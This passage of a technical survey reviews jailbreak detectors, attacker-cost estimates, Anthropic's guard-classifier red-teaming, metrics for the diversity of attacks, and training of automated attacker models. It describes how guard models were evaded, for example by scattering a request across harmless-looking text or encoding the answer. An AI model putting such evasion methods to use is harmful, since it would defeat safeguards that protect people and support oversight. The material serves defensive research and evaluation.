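r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ m_j, summed from j = 1 to k.

Suppose k is 2 and the nearest reference prompts are, in order, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones are in positions 1 and 4, so r is 2.5. If the two nearest prompts were both harmless, r would be 1.5. MTK records how r changes from layer to layer and flags sequences that are unusual for harmless prompts.

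On Llama 2 7B, MTK achieved an average AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks. Its inventors also tested a version of GCG designed to evade detection while still obtaining an answer. The detection rate of HiddenDetect, an earlier detector, fell to almost zero, but MTK still caught 85% of the attacks designed against it on Vicuna 7B. That is encouraging, but ranking neighbours may make a detector particularly hard to evade with gradient-based attacks without making it hard for a person or a language model to fool.

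*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) retested MTK with more realistic harmless prompts. A threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of written instructions flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of messages from real chatbot users, depending on the model. A service that used this threshold would turn away far more innocent users than intended.

When the threshold was reset using real messages, MTK detected an average of 55% to 74% of attacks across twelve families. With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, it detected only 12.5% to 37%. These averages include some attacks that MTK missed almost entirely. On Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, an attack that adds an optimised suffix, but detected 0.2% of SAA prompts at the 5% threshold.

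A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost no attacks if the attack prompts score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few that determine the threshold. On Llama 2, raising the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. A perplexity filter, one of the oldest defences, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, but its average detection rate across all twelve attack families was only 12% to 25%.

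The choice of reference prompts turned out to matter a great deal, even though none of the originals were jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA:

| Model | SAA detected, before and after | Other eleven families detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
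| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

The change fixed the gap for SAA on three models but made detection of the other attack families somewhat worse. On Mistral, it made detection of every family worse, including SAA. Using the same number of ordinary malicious prompts as replacements had little effect on Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the improvement on those two models came from the resemblance to SAA. Developers who patch a detector for one new attack therefore need to retest it on older attacks.

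MTK's original results may also have been unusually good. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released program with 50 random seeds for each model, the seed its inventors had chosen gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim's team does not suggest a reason. The attacks they used were all ready-made, so an attacker could make MTK fail without knowing about it.

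*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector for models that accept both images and text. The detector trains only on safe inputs. It gave difficult academic questions on subjects far from its training data similar scores to ordinary safe inputs, which suggests that it does not flag questions just because they are unusual. However, the paper sets the detection threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for safe inputs, so the detector flags about one safe input in ten by design.

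### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence that eventually fails can still be useful if breaking it takes a long time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The figure matches the rise that Davies reported and probably comes from the same tests. An increase that large would presumably deter many would-be attackers. AISI cautions that the time needed is rising only for some models and some categories of request.

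FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks varies more than a hundredfold among four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though a cheaper method could exist among attacks it did not try.

Estimates of this kind measure how hard an attack is to discover. If the attack is a reusable template and its inventor shares it, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Making attacks harder to discover therefore works best together with rapid retraining, which limits how long each one remains useful.

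Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the most detailed record for a production system. An earlier version of the system used separate guard models for the prompt and the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a request among harmless-looking pieces of text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it. Anthropic responded with a single guard model that reads the answer together with the prompt, and later added a first screen of all traffic by a model that needs less compute.

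Anthropic paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard models for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
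| One guard model for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screening model, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate of vulnerabilities per query halved, but the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about a fifth of the time. The time needed to find a universal attack rose from an average of 27 hours across four discoveries to 100 hours for a single discovery. The difference is promising, but one discovery is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

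The final version adds a probe and has the best results. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the seven combined defences on Vicuna refused most harmless prompts. The systems are not directly comparable, since Anthropic's covers a few narrow subjects and Vicuna's defences had to handle every kind of forbidden request. Still, the results show that a strongly protected model can remain useful to ordinary people.

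The paid attackers were probably not the most capable opponents. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with the lightweight screening model, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI also reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier, produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

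## How the diversity of attacks is measured

Stopping 95 of 100 attacks is harder for a defence if the attacks differ from one another than if they are small variations on a single template. Researchers measure attack diversity in several ways because attacks can differ in wording, meaning, strategy or the requests they succeed on, and a set of attacks can be varied in one respect and repetitive in another.

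An attack method's success rate is a poor guide to the diversity of its attacks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for prompt injections against AI agents and reports tests of two restricted versions. The version that only looked for new weaknesses succeeded in 40.0% of its attempts and found 81 distinct combinations of method, entry point and consequence. The version that only pursued weaknesses suggested by an initial analysis succeeded in 45.5% of its attempts but found only 24 combinations.

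### Wording

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat one another's words. It adapts BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. For N attacks,

self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(xᵢ; the other attacks), summed from i = 1 to N.

BLEU finds the share of a text's single words that also occur in the comparison texts, then does the same for its sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the result for very short texts. A self-BLEU near 1 means the attacks are almost copies of one another, and a lower value means more varied wording. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of self-BLEU that compares each text only with earlier ones.

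Two prompts can use different words and still be the same attack. If one customer asks the bookshop's chatbot to "name the murderer" and another asks it to "identify that killer", the prompts share no words, so their self-BLEU is 0. Nonsense strings cause the same problem, since two runs of GCG can produce strings with no words in common.

Self-BLEU can also underestimate diversity. Suppose an attacker keeps a page-long story about a librarian and changes only the last sentence, to ask for the answer in Morse code. The strategy has changed, but Self-BLEU rates the two prompts as very similar because nearly all their words are the same.

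### Meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of diversity in meaning is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of attacks:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))/2, summed over all pairs,

where n is the number of attacks, eᵢ is the embedding of attack i, and cos is cosine similarity. If three prompts have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45, and D is 0.25. The two requests for the murderer's name would probably have a small distance, which is an improvement on self-BLEU.

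The main weakness of this measure is that the payload affects an embedding much more than the strategy does. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, had a language model write attack prompts for 50 requests using named strategies. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between prompts with two embedding models:

| What the two prompts share | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | text-embedding-3-large |
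|---|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Request only | 0.649 | 0.595 |
| Strategy only | 0.347 | 0.401 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by less than 0.1, while changing the request lowered it by about 0.3 or more. An attacker who puts 100 unrelated requests into one template can therefore get a good diversity score.

One way to keep differences between requests from inflating the diversity score is to compare only attacks on the same request. Another is to transform the embeddings so that a linear classifier can no longer identify the request in a prompt, although more complicated traces of it may remain. For ADV-LLM, one of the attackers that Song and colleagues tested, this transformation reduced the score on a set of 520 requests from 0.305 to 0.004, which means that nearly all of its apparent diversity came from the requests.

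These choices also change which attacker looks most diverse. The table shows five of the ten attackers in the comparison, using requests from HarmBench:

| Attacker | Same request | All requests | Same request, request information removed | All requests, request information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.258 | 0.420 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.213 | 0.442 | 0.288 | 0.320 |
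| TROJail | 0.219 | 0.425 | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| SEMA | 0.122 | 0.372 | 0.171 | 0.197 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.253 | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.363 |

CoFiBreak, an attacker model trained to vary its attacks, ranks seventh of the ten when the score compares prompts across all requests, and second once the request information is removed. Song and colleagues recommend removing this information. Doing so favours their own method, but the ADV-LLM result is a good reason to agree with them.

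Even a corrected distance does not show how prompts differ. If a customer fills in the same catalogue card three times, posing as a librarian, a museum curator and a stamp dealer, the embeddings will differ because the characters and settings do, even if all three prompts use the same strategy.

### Strategy

Researchers measure diversity of strategy by labelling each attack with a category and counting the categories. Wang and colleagues use a 154-cell grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. A cell counts as filled even if its best prompt draws only a mildly harmful answer, so they also report the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell.

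Coverage ignores how often each category occurs. If an attacker uses one strategy 1,000 times and ten others once each, the coverage is the same as if it had used all eleven equally. He and colleagues use two indices that take frequency into account. If pₖ is the share of successes in category k, and the list has K categories,

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K.

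The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two successful attacks drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Normalised entropy is 0 when all successful attacks are in one category and 1 when they are spread evenly across all the categories on the list.

Suppose the bookshop records ten successful attacks: seven with the catalogue card, two in Morse code and one in Welsh. The Gini–Simpson index is

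1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46,

and the normalised entropy is 0.802/1.099, or 0.73. Small samples make the Gini–Simpson index slightly too low on average. The corrected version draws the two successes without replacement, which gives 1 − (7×6 + 2×1 + 1×0)/(10×9), or 0.51.

The two indices can disagree about which of two sets is more diverse:

| Successes with each strategy | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy, list of 3 | Normalised entropy, list of 10 |
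|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 5, 5 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The even split scores higher on the Gini–Simpson index, which depends mostly on the common strategies, but the set with three strategies scores higher on entropy because entropy gives more weight to rare strategies. Adding seven unused strategies to the list halves the entropy, even if the attacks stay the same.

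Both indices treat every pair of categories as equally different. If the list has separate categories for librarians and museum curators, switching between them counts as much as switching from role-play to Morse code.

Measured diversity also depends on what the categories describe. When He and colleagues tested prompt injection, four attacker models had almost the same normalised entropy for attack methods, between 0.77 and 0.79, but the same measure for consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used about as balanced a mix of methods as the others but concentrated on a narrower range of consequences, a difference that measuring methods alone would not have shown.

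### Comparing attackers with unequal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes will usually have used more strategies, simply because it has had more chances. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. They solve it with a method called rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller sample would have contained.

Applied to attacks, rarefaction puts an attacker's successes in random order, counts the distinct strategies among the first x, and averages the count over many orders. The exact average is

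S(x) = Σ [1 − C(N − nₖ, x)/C(N, x)], summed over all strategies,

where N is the number of successes, nₖ is the number that used strategy k, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the bookshop's ten attacks, a random three would contain 0.99 + 0.53 + 0.30 strategies on average, or about 1.8. If another attacker had only three successes but used two strategies, it would be slightly more varied at an equal number of successes, despite its lower total.

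Song and colleagues used rarefaction to compare the diversity of CoFiBreak's attacks with that of five other attackers, using a list of 397 narrow strategies. For each message in a successful conversation, an embedding model found the 20 closest strategies on the list. GPT-4o mini then chose the ones that applied and had to quote a passage as evidence for each. The researchers averaged the counts over 80 random orders.

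The main comparison was with SEMA, a highly effective attacker trained only to succeed. For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The embedding score, which measures diversity in meaning, also differed between these two attackers, at 0.363 for CoFiBreak and 0.197 for SEMA. TROJail's score of 0.366 was almost the same as CoFiBreak's, but CoFiBreak used more strategies on all three models, at every number of successes that both attackers reached.

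The exact ratios depend on the list. Song and colleagues did not merge similar entries, so closely related techniques may count separately. Some entries, such as one for requests for suppliers of illegal goods, also describe what the attacker wants more than how the attacker asks for it. An attacker that succeeds on a wider range of requests could match more of these entries without using more strategies.

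The same number of successes can also contain different amounts of text. A conversation with several messages gives the labelling model more opportunities to find a strategy than a single prompt does. This could exaggerate CoFiBreak's lead over the single-prompt attackers, but it is less likely to explain its lead over SEMA, which also spreads each request over several messages.

### The chance that the next attack is of a new kind

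Rarefaction describes the attacks already collected. Defenders would also like to know how likely the next attack is to use a strategy they have never recorded. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and the standard way to estimate it is the Good–Turing formula:

estimated missing mass = f₁/N,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among N observations. In the bookshop's records, only the attack in Welsh is the sole example of its kind, so the estimate is 1/10, or 10%.

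One way to understand the formula is to remove each attack in turn and check whether the other nine include one of the same kind. Only the attack in Welsh has no match, so one attack in ten would have been new. The estimate also equals the last rise in the rarefaction curve, from 2.9 strategies after nine attacks to 3 after ten.

The formula tends to slightly overestimate the missing mass, because a kind that has occurred once is no longer unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated software with 20 equally common faults. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true missing mass was 27.7%. The estimate was still lower than the true value in 47% of the simulated samples.

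With few observations, the estimate is also very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an earlier guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

At 95% confidence, this guarantee allows an error of about 52 percentage points with 100 observations, 16 with 1,000 and 5 with 10,000. With ten observations, the allowed error exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee puts no limit on the error in the bookshop's 10%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and typical errors are smaller.

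Developers also often check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, which assumes that they chose the number of tests in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised a bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. They tried it on recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

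Attacks are harder to predict than those ordinary failures because attackers respond to defences. The Good–Turing formula assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the missing mass, which is the chance that the next observation is of a new kind, can only fall as more kinds appear. But once the bookshop blocks the catalogue card, the customers who were using it have a reason to invent another attack, and that chance may rise.

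Li and colleagues can allow for a change in the mix of tasks by giving more weight to tests that resemble future use. To do this, they must know how much more or less common each task will become, and the change must stay within a fixed limit. A defender rarely has such information about attackers. Li and colleagues write that "the problem would be hopeless" if the probability of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because past tests would be no guide to future ones.

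The estimate also applies only to the source of the observations. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that programmers already use the formula to decide when to stop fuzzing, the automated testing method that inspired GPTFuzzer. In fuzzing, the formula estimates what the testing program would find next, which can be very different from what users will encounter. Similarly, an estimate from CoFiBreak's attacks would describe CoFiBreak's next attack, but a human attacker might do something else. Published attacks are not a random sample either, since researchers have more reason to publish an attack if it is new.

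### The requests that attacks succeed on

Two attacks can use different strategies and still succeed on exactly the same requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measure this kind of diversity by comparing variants of an attack, such as the same method with different templates or settings. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds:

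union coverage = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sᵥ| / n,

where Sᵢ is the set of requests on which variant i succeeds, v is the number of variants and n is the number of requests. Their other measure, variant sensitivity, compares the best variant with the average one:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is 0 if all the variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works.

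Suppose a customer tries three versions of the catalogue card on ten novels. The first reveals the endings of novels 1, 2 and 3, the second reveals those of 3 and 4, and the third reveals only that of 5. The success rates are 30%, 20% and 10%, so the best is 30% and the mean is 20%. Union coverage is 50%, because the three versions together reveal five of the ten endings, and variant sensitivity is (30 − 20)/30, or 0.33. If the bookshop looked only at the best version, it would underestimate how many endings could leak.

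Maple and colleagues tested PAIR with three templates on 100 requests. The last row of the table, calculated from their success rates, gives the coverage to expect if the templates succeeded independently of one another and no request were easier than the rest:

| Template | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 69% | 75% |
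| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |
| Expected if independent | 93% | 96% |

The templates are described as complementary because together they succeed on many more requests than the best one alone. But the combined rates are slightly below those expected if each template's successes were independent of the others', so the templates do not seem to specialise in different requests. The three catalogue cards together achieved 50%, almost exactly the 49.6% expected under independence.

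The measures gave more extreme results for a method that teaches the model an invented alphabet and then writes the request in it. Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings on each model:

| Model | Best setting | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

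A developer who saw only the 17% for Llama would greatly overestimate the model's safety against someone willing to try all 36 settings. On Mistral, however, the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not encoded. Maple and colleagues do not report how often the plain requests succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much the method contributed.

Variant sensitivity also depends on which variants the researchers include. On Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving those out would reduce variant sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52, while the best success rate and union coverage would stay the same. A high value can therefore mean that an attack is fragile, or that the researchers included many settings that don't work.

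Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate is not the only one that matters, because a capable attacker can use several variants, not just the best one. They accept that the best rate is a valid measure of the strongest single variant. The mean is also useful because it indicates how well an attacker would do by choosing a variant at random.

### More variants or more attempts?

Trying 36 variants also gives an attacker 36 attempts at each request, and repeated attempts can raise coverage without any variety in the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). The model gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request.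 The judges were not identical, but the comparison suggests that the jailbreak added little to the effect of repeated attempts.

Union coverage therefore needs a baseline in which one variant gets the same number of attempts as all the variants together. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 100% coverage on Mistral came from differences between the settings.

The average success rate does not show how successes are distributed across requests. Suppose a chatbot always reveals the endings of two novels out of ten and never reveals the others. It will have revealed 20% of the endings after one attempt at each, and still 20% after 49. If it instead has a 20% chance of revealing any ending on each attempt, it will have revealed about 20% after one attempt but almost all of them after 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. Raising the temperature left the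 success rate for single answers at about 20%, except at the highest settings, but spread the successes over more requests, so the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but allowed its own method 392 answers per request and GCG only one. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna and a story template on 32%. When they reduced the rewriting attack from five searches to one and gave the template five answers instead of one, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the template's rose to 66%.

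### Judges and category lists

A judge's errors affect every measure that counts successes. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

(1 − false negative rate) × α + false positive rate × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge misses 24% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it reports a rate of 46%. If it misses 10% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it reports 60%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare models or attacks.

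False positives inflate union coverage more than they inflate an average, because a single one is enough to count an attack on a request as successful. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that flags 1% of harmless answers would report a success for about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts on each, even if every answer were harmless. With 36 variants, the figure would be about 30%. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If the judge repeats the same mistake on the same request, the inflation will be smaller.

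The list of requests can also be faulty. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment came from a published test set with ten requests in each category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. High coverage of such a list is weak evidence that an attack can obtain a wide range of harmful answers.

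Labelling errors matter most for rare strategies. If the bookshop mistakenly records one of its seven catalogue cards as a separate strategy, the split becomes 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the Good–Turing estimate doubles from 10% to 20%.

The estimate depends even more on how finely the list divides attacks. The estimated chance of a new kind is 0% if every attack belongs to one broad category, and 100% if each attack counts as its own kind. During training, CoFiBreak used a list of only seven strategies, on which two very different attackers could easily get the same score. The list of 397 can distinguish them, but may also count trivial differences.

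Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure of any kind as new only if existing fixes would not deal with it. For a defender, this may be the most useful definition of a new attack. By this definition, a reworded catalogue card is new for a bookshop that filters for the old wording, but not for one whose guard model detects the question on the card.

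## Training diverse attackers, and training models on their attacks

Before releasing a model, a developer can train an attacker model to find jailbreaks and then train the original model to refuse them. This refusal training is most useful when the attacker has found many different weaknesses, but reinforcement learning tends to produce attackers that keep exploiting the same few.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

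Suppose an attacker writes prompt x with probability π(x), and the prompt succeeds with probability R(x). Training for success alone maximises

Σ π(x) × R(x), summed over all possible prompts.

The sum is highest when the attacker always writes the prompt with the highest R. If two prompts tie for the highest R, writing only one scores as well as alternating between them, so the reward doesn't favour keeping both.

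A small difference in success can eliminate a strategy. Suppose an attacker targeting the bookshop's chatbot starts by using the catalogue card and Morse code equally often. The card succeeds 50% of the time and Morse code 40%. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies a strategy's share of the prompts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The card's share reaches 90% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, even though Morse code still succeeds 40% of the time.

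Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. In each round of training, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 forbidden requests, and a classifier marked each prompt as a success or a failure. Training then compared each prompt with the others for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

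If four of the 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes prompts like the successes more likely. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, whether the prompts are varied or nearly identical. After every second attacker update, the target model was also trained to refuse successful attacks.

Tava measured the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. Success is the share of 26 other requests on which the attacker's first prompt worked against the original target:

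| Attacker updates | Spread kept, runs 1, 2 and 3 | First-prompt success, runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 8 | 108%, 84%, 79% | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 16 | 67%, 77%, 79% | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 24 | 63%, 61%, 63% | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three attackers ended up far more successful and much less varied. Success did not rise steadily, but run 1's drop from 92% to 85% is a difference of only two requests.

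Longer prompts explain part of the fall in spread. The attackers' prompts grew longer during training, and long prompts for the same request tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the final figures rose to between 68% and 72%. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that the spread had fallen, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are.

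The share of successful attacks that used hypothetical or fictional framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Run 3 still had a fairly even mix of four strategies at the end, yet it lost about as much spread as the other runs. Attacks can therefore become more alike within each strategy, and counting strategies would not reveal this.

### Where the narrowing comes from

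One possible explanation is that the target learns to refuse most attacks and leaves the attacker with only a few that work. To test this, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the training with a target that never changed, and again with the attacker's learning rate halved:

| Training | Spread kept after 12 updates | Spread kept after 24 updates | Share of all attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
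|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and target both learn | 89% | 55% | 84% |
| Target never changes | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| Attacker's learning rate halved | 100% | 71% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the target never changed, so narrowing doesn't require training the target. Training the target may delay the narrowing, but each version was run only once, and the first two versions differed by 16 percentage points at the two-update stage even though their settings had been identical until then.

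With a lower learning rate, the attacks lost variety more slowly, but their success rate also rose more slowly. At success rates between 40% and 60%, the attacker trained at the lower rate had kept less of its variety than the standard one.

The evidence suggests that the reward is the cause. In all 72 attacker updates from the three original runs, the successful prompts were more alike than valid prompts as a whole. In the new experiments, prompts that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure, even when the target never changed.

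By the end of the standard run, at least 83% of the training prompts began with the same four words. During the last six updates, prompts with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts with other openings. The attacker had mostly stopped producing prompts that still worked about half the time.

A measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed, because even the trained attacker's prompts had few such sequences in common. A developer who relied on this measure would have missed the narrowing.

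The case against the reward is inconclusive, because Tava did not test a different reward or check whether each update made the successful prompts more likely. In the original runs, strategies overrepresented among the successes did not consistently become more common in the next round.

### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward novelty as well as success:

total reward = success + λ × novelty,

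where λ is the weight given to novelty. In a method that Hong and colleagues published in 2024, a prompt earns more if its wording and embedding differ from those of the attacker's earlier prompts.

Choosing λ is difficult. If it is too low, the attacker still settles on a narrow range of prompts. If it is too high, the attacker can earn most of its reward from unusual prompts that don't work, such as a series of different poems about teapots that never get the bookshop's chatbot to reveal who the murderer is.

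Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that novelty rewards produced no successful attacks on Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2B. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested novelty rewards on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of successful prompts fell from 92% to 37%, while the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts rose only from three to four. Both teams were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the novelty reward carefully, so it might do better with more tuning.

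### The best attack in each cell of a grid

Quality-diversity search keeps attacks varied by limiting which ones compete. In Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, each cell of a grid represents one kind of harm and one style of attack. A language model alters prompts already in the grid, and a new prompt replaces the one in its cell if it works better. A very effective prompt written as a catalogue card therefore can't displace a weaker one in Morse code, because they belong in different cells.

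Rainbow Teaming searches for individual prompts and doesn't train an attacker. Wang and colleagues, whose grid has 154 cells, train four attackers and give each a different set of styles. At each step, an attacker receives a kind of harm and a style to aim for. Its reward is

P(intended harm) × P(intended style) × harm score,

averaged over the target's answers. If the judges give a 90% probability to the intended harm and 80% to the intended style, and the answer's harm score is 0.5, the reward is 0.36. An attacker that ignores its instructions and repeats an old success earns little.

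The table gives the share of cells filled on three target models. It includes a GFlowNet, the type of attacker described in the next part:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning without a diversity reward | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four attackers with assigned styles | 96% | 98% | 98% |

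On Llama 3.1, the average harm score in the filled cells was about 0.7 for all three trained methods, so the four attackers did better because they filled more cells, not because their prompts were stronger.

Some of the improvement comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Before any reinforcement learning, attackers filled 75% to 83% of the grid when their training examples were labelled with cells, and 60% to 73% when they were not.

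The comparison favours the four attackers because they are rewarded for filling the same cells that the test counts. They kept their lead when a model not used in training relabelled the styles, so the lead wasn't only due to exploiting how one judge labels them. But the grid has only 11 styles, and the attackers get no credit for inventing a new one, so the method is better suited to filling gaps among known types of attack than to finding new types.

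### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts.

If only three prompts are possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a perfectly trained GFlowNet generates them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. An attacker trained only to maximise reward would end up generating the first one every time.

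Weak prompts can outweigh strong ones because there are so many of them. A million prompts with a reward of 0.01 each have a total reward of 10,000, compared with 90 for a hundred prompts with a reward of 0.9 each. A GFlowNet would then write almost only weak prompts. Raising every reward to the tenth power reverses this, but if the power is too high, the GFlowNet concentrates on a few prompts again.

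Lee and colleagues added a second training stage that made this balance easier to get right. They saved the effective and fluent prompts that the GFlowNet found during training, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. On Gemma 2B, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%.

In their experiments, varied prompts also worked on more models. An attacker trained only for reward succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma 2B but had learned to write almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts worked 91% of the time on one of ten other models and never on the other nine. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, with success rates between 23% and 77%.

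Another difficulty is that a GFlowNet has to estimate Z without being able to add up the rewards of all possible prompts. The older method learns Z along with the attacker by minimising

[log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)]².

A poor estimate of Z can make training unstable and narrow the attacks again. Kwon and colleagues avoid estimating it by comparing two prompts at a time:

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

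For prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the expression is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt three times as often as the second. Z cancels out because it would divide both probabilities. If the expression is zero for every pair, all the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, as intended.

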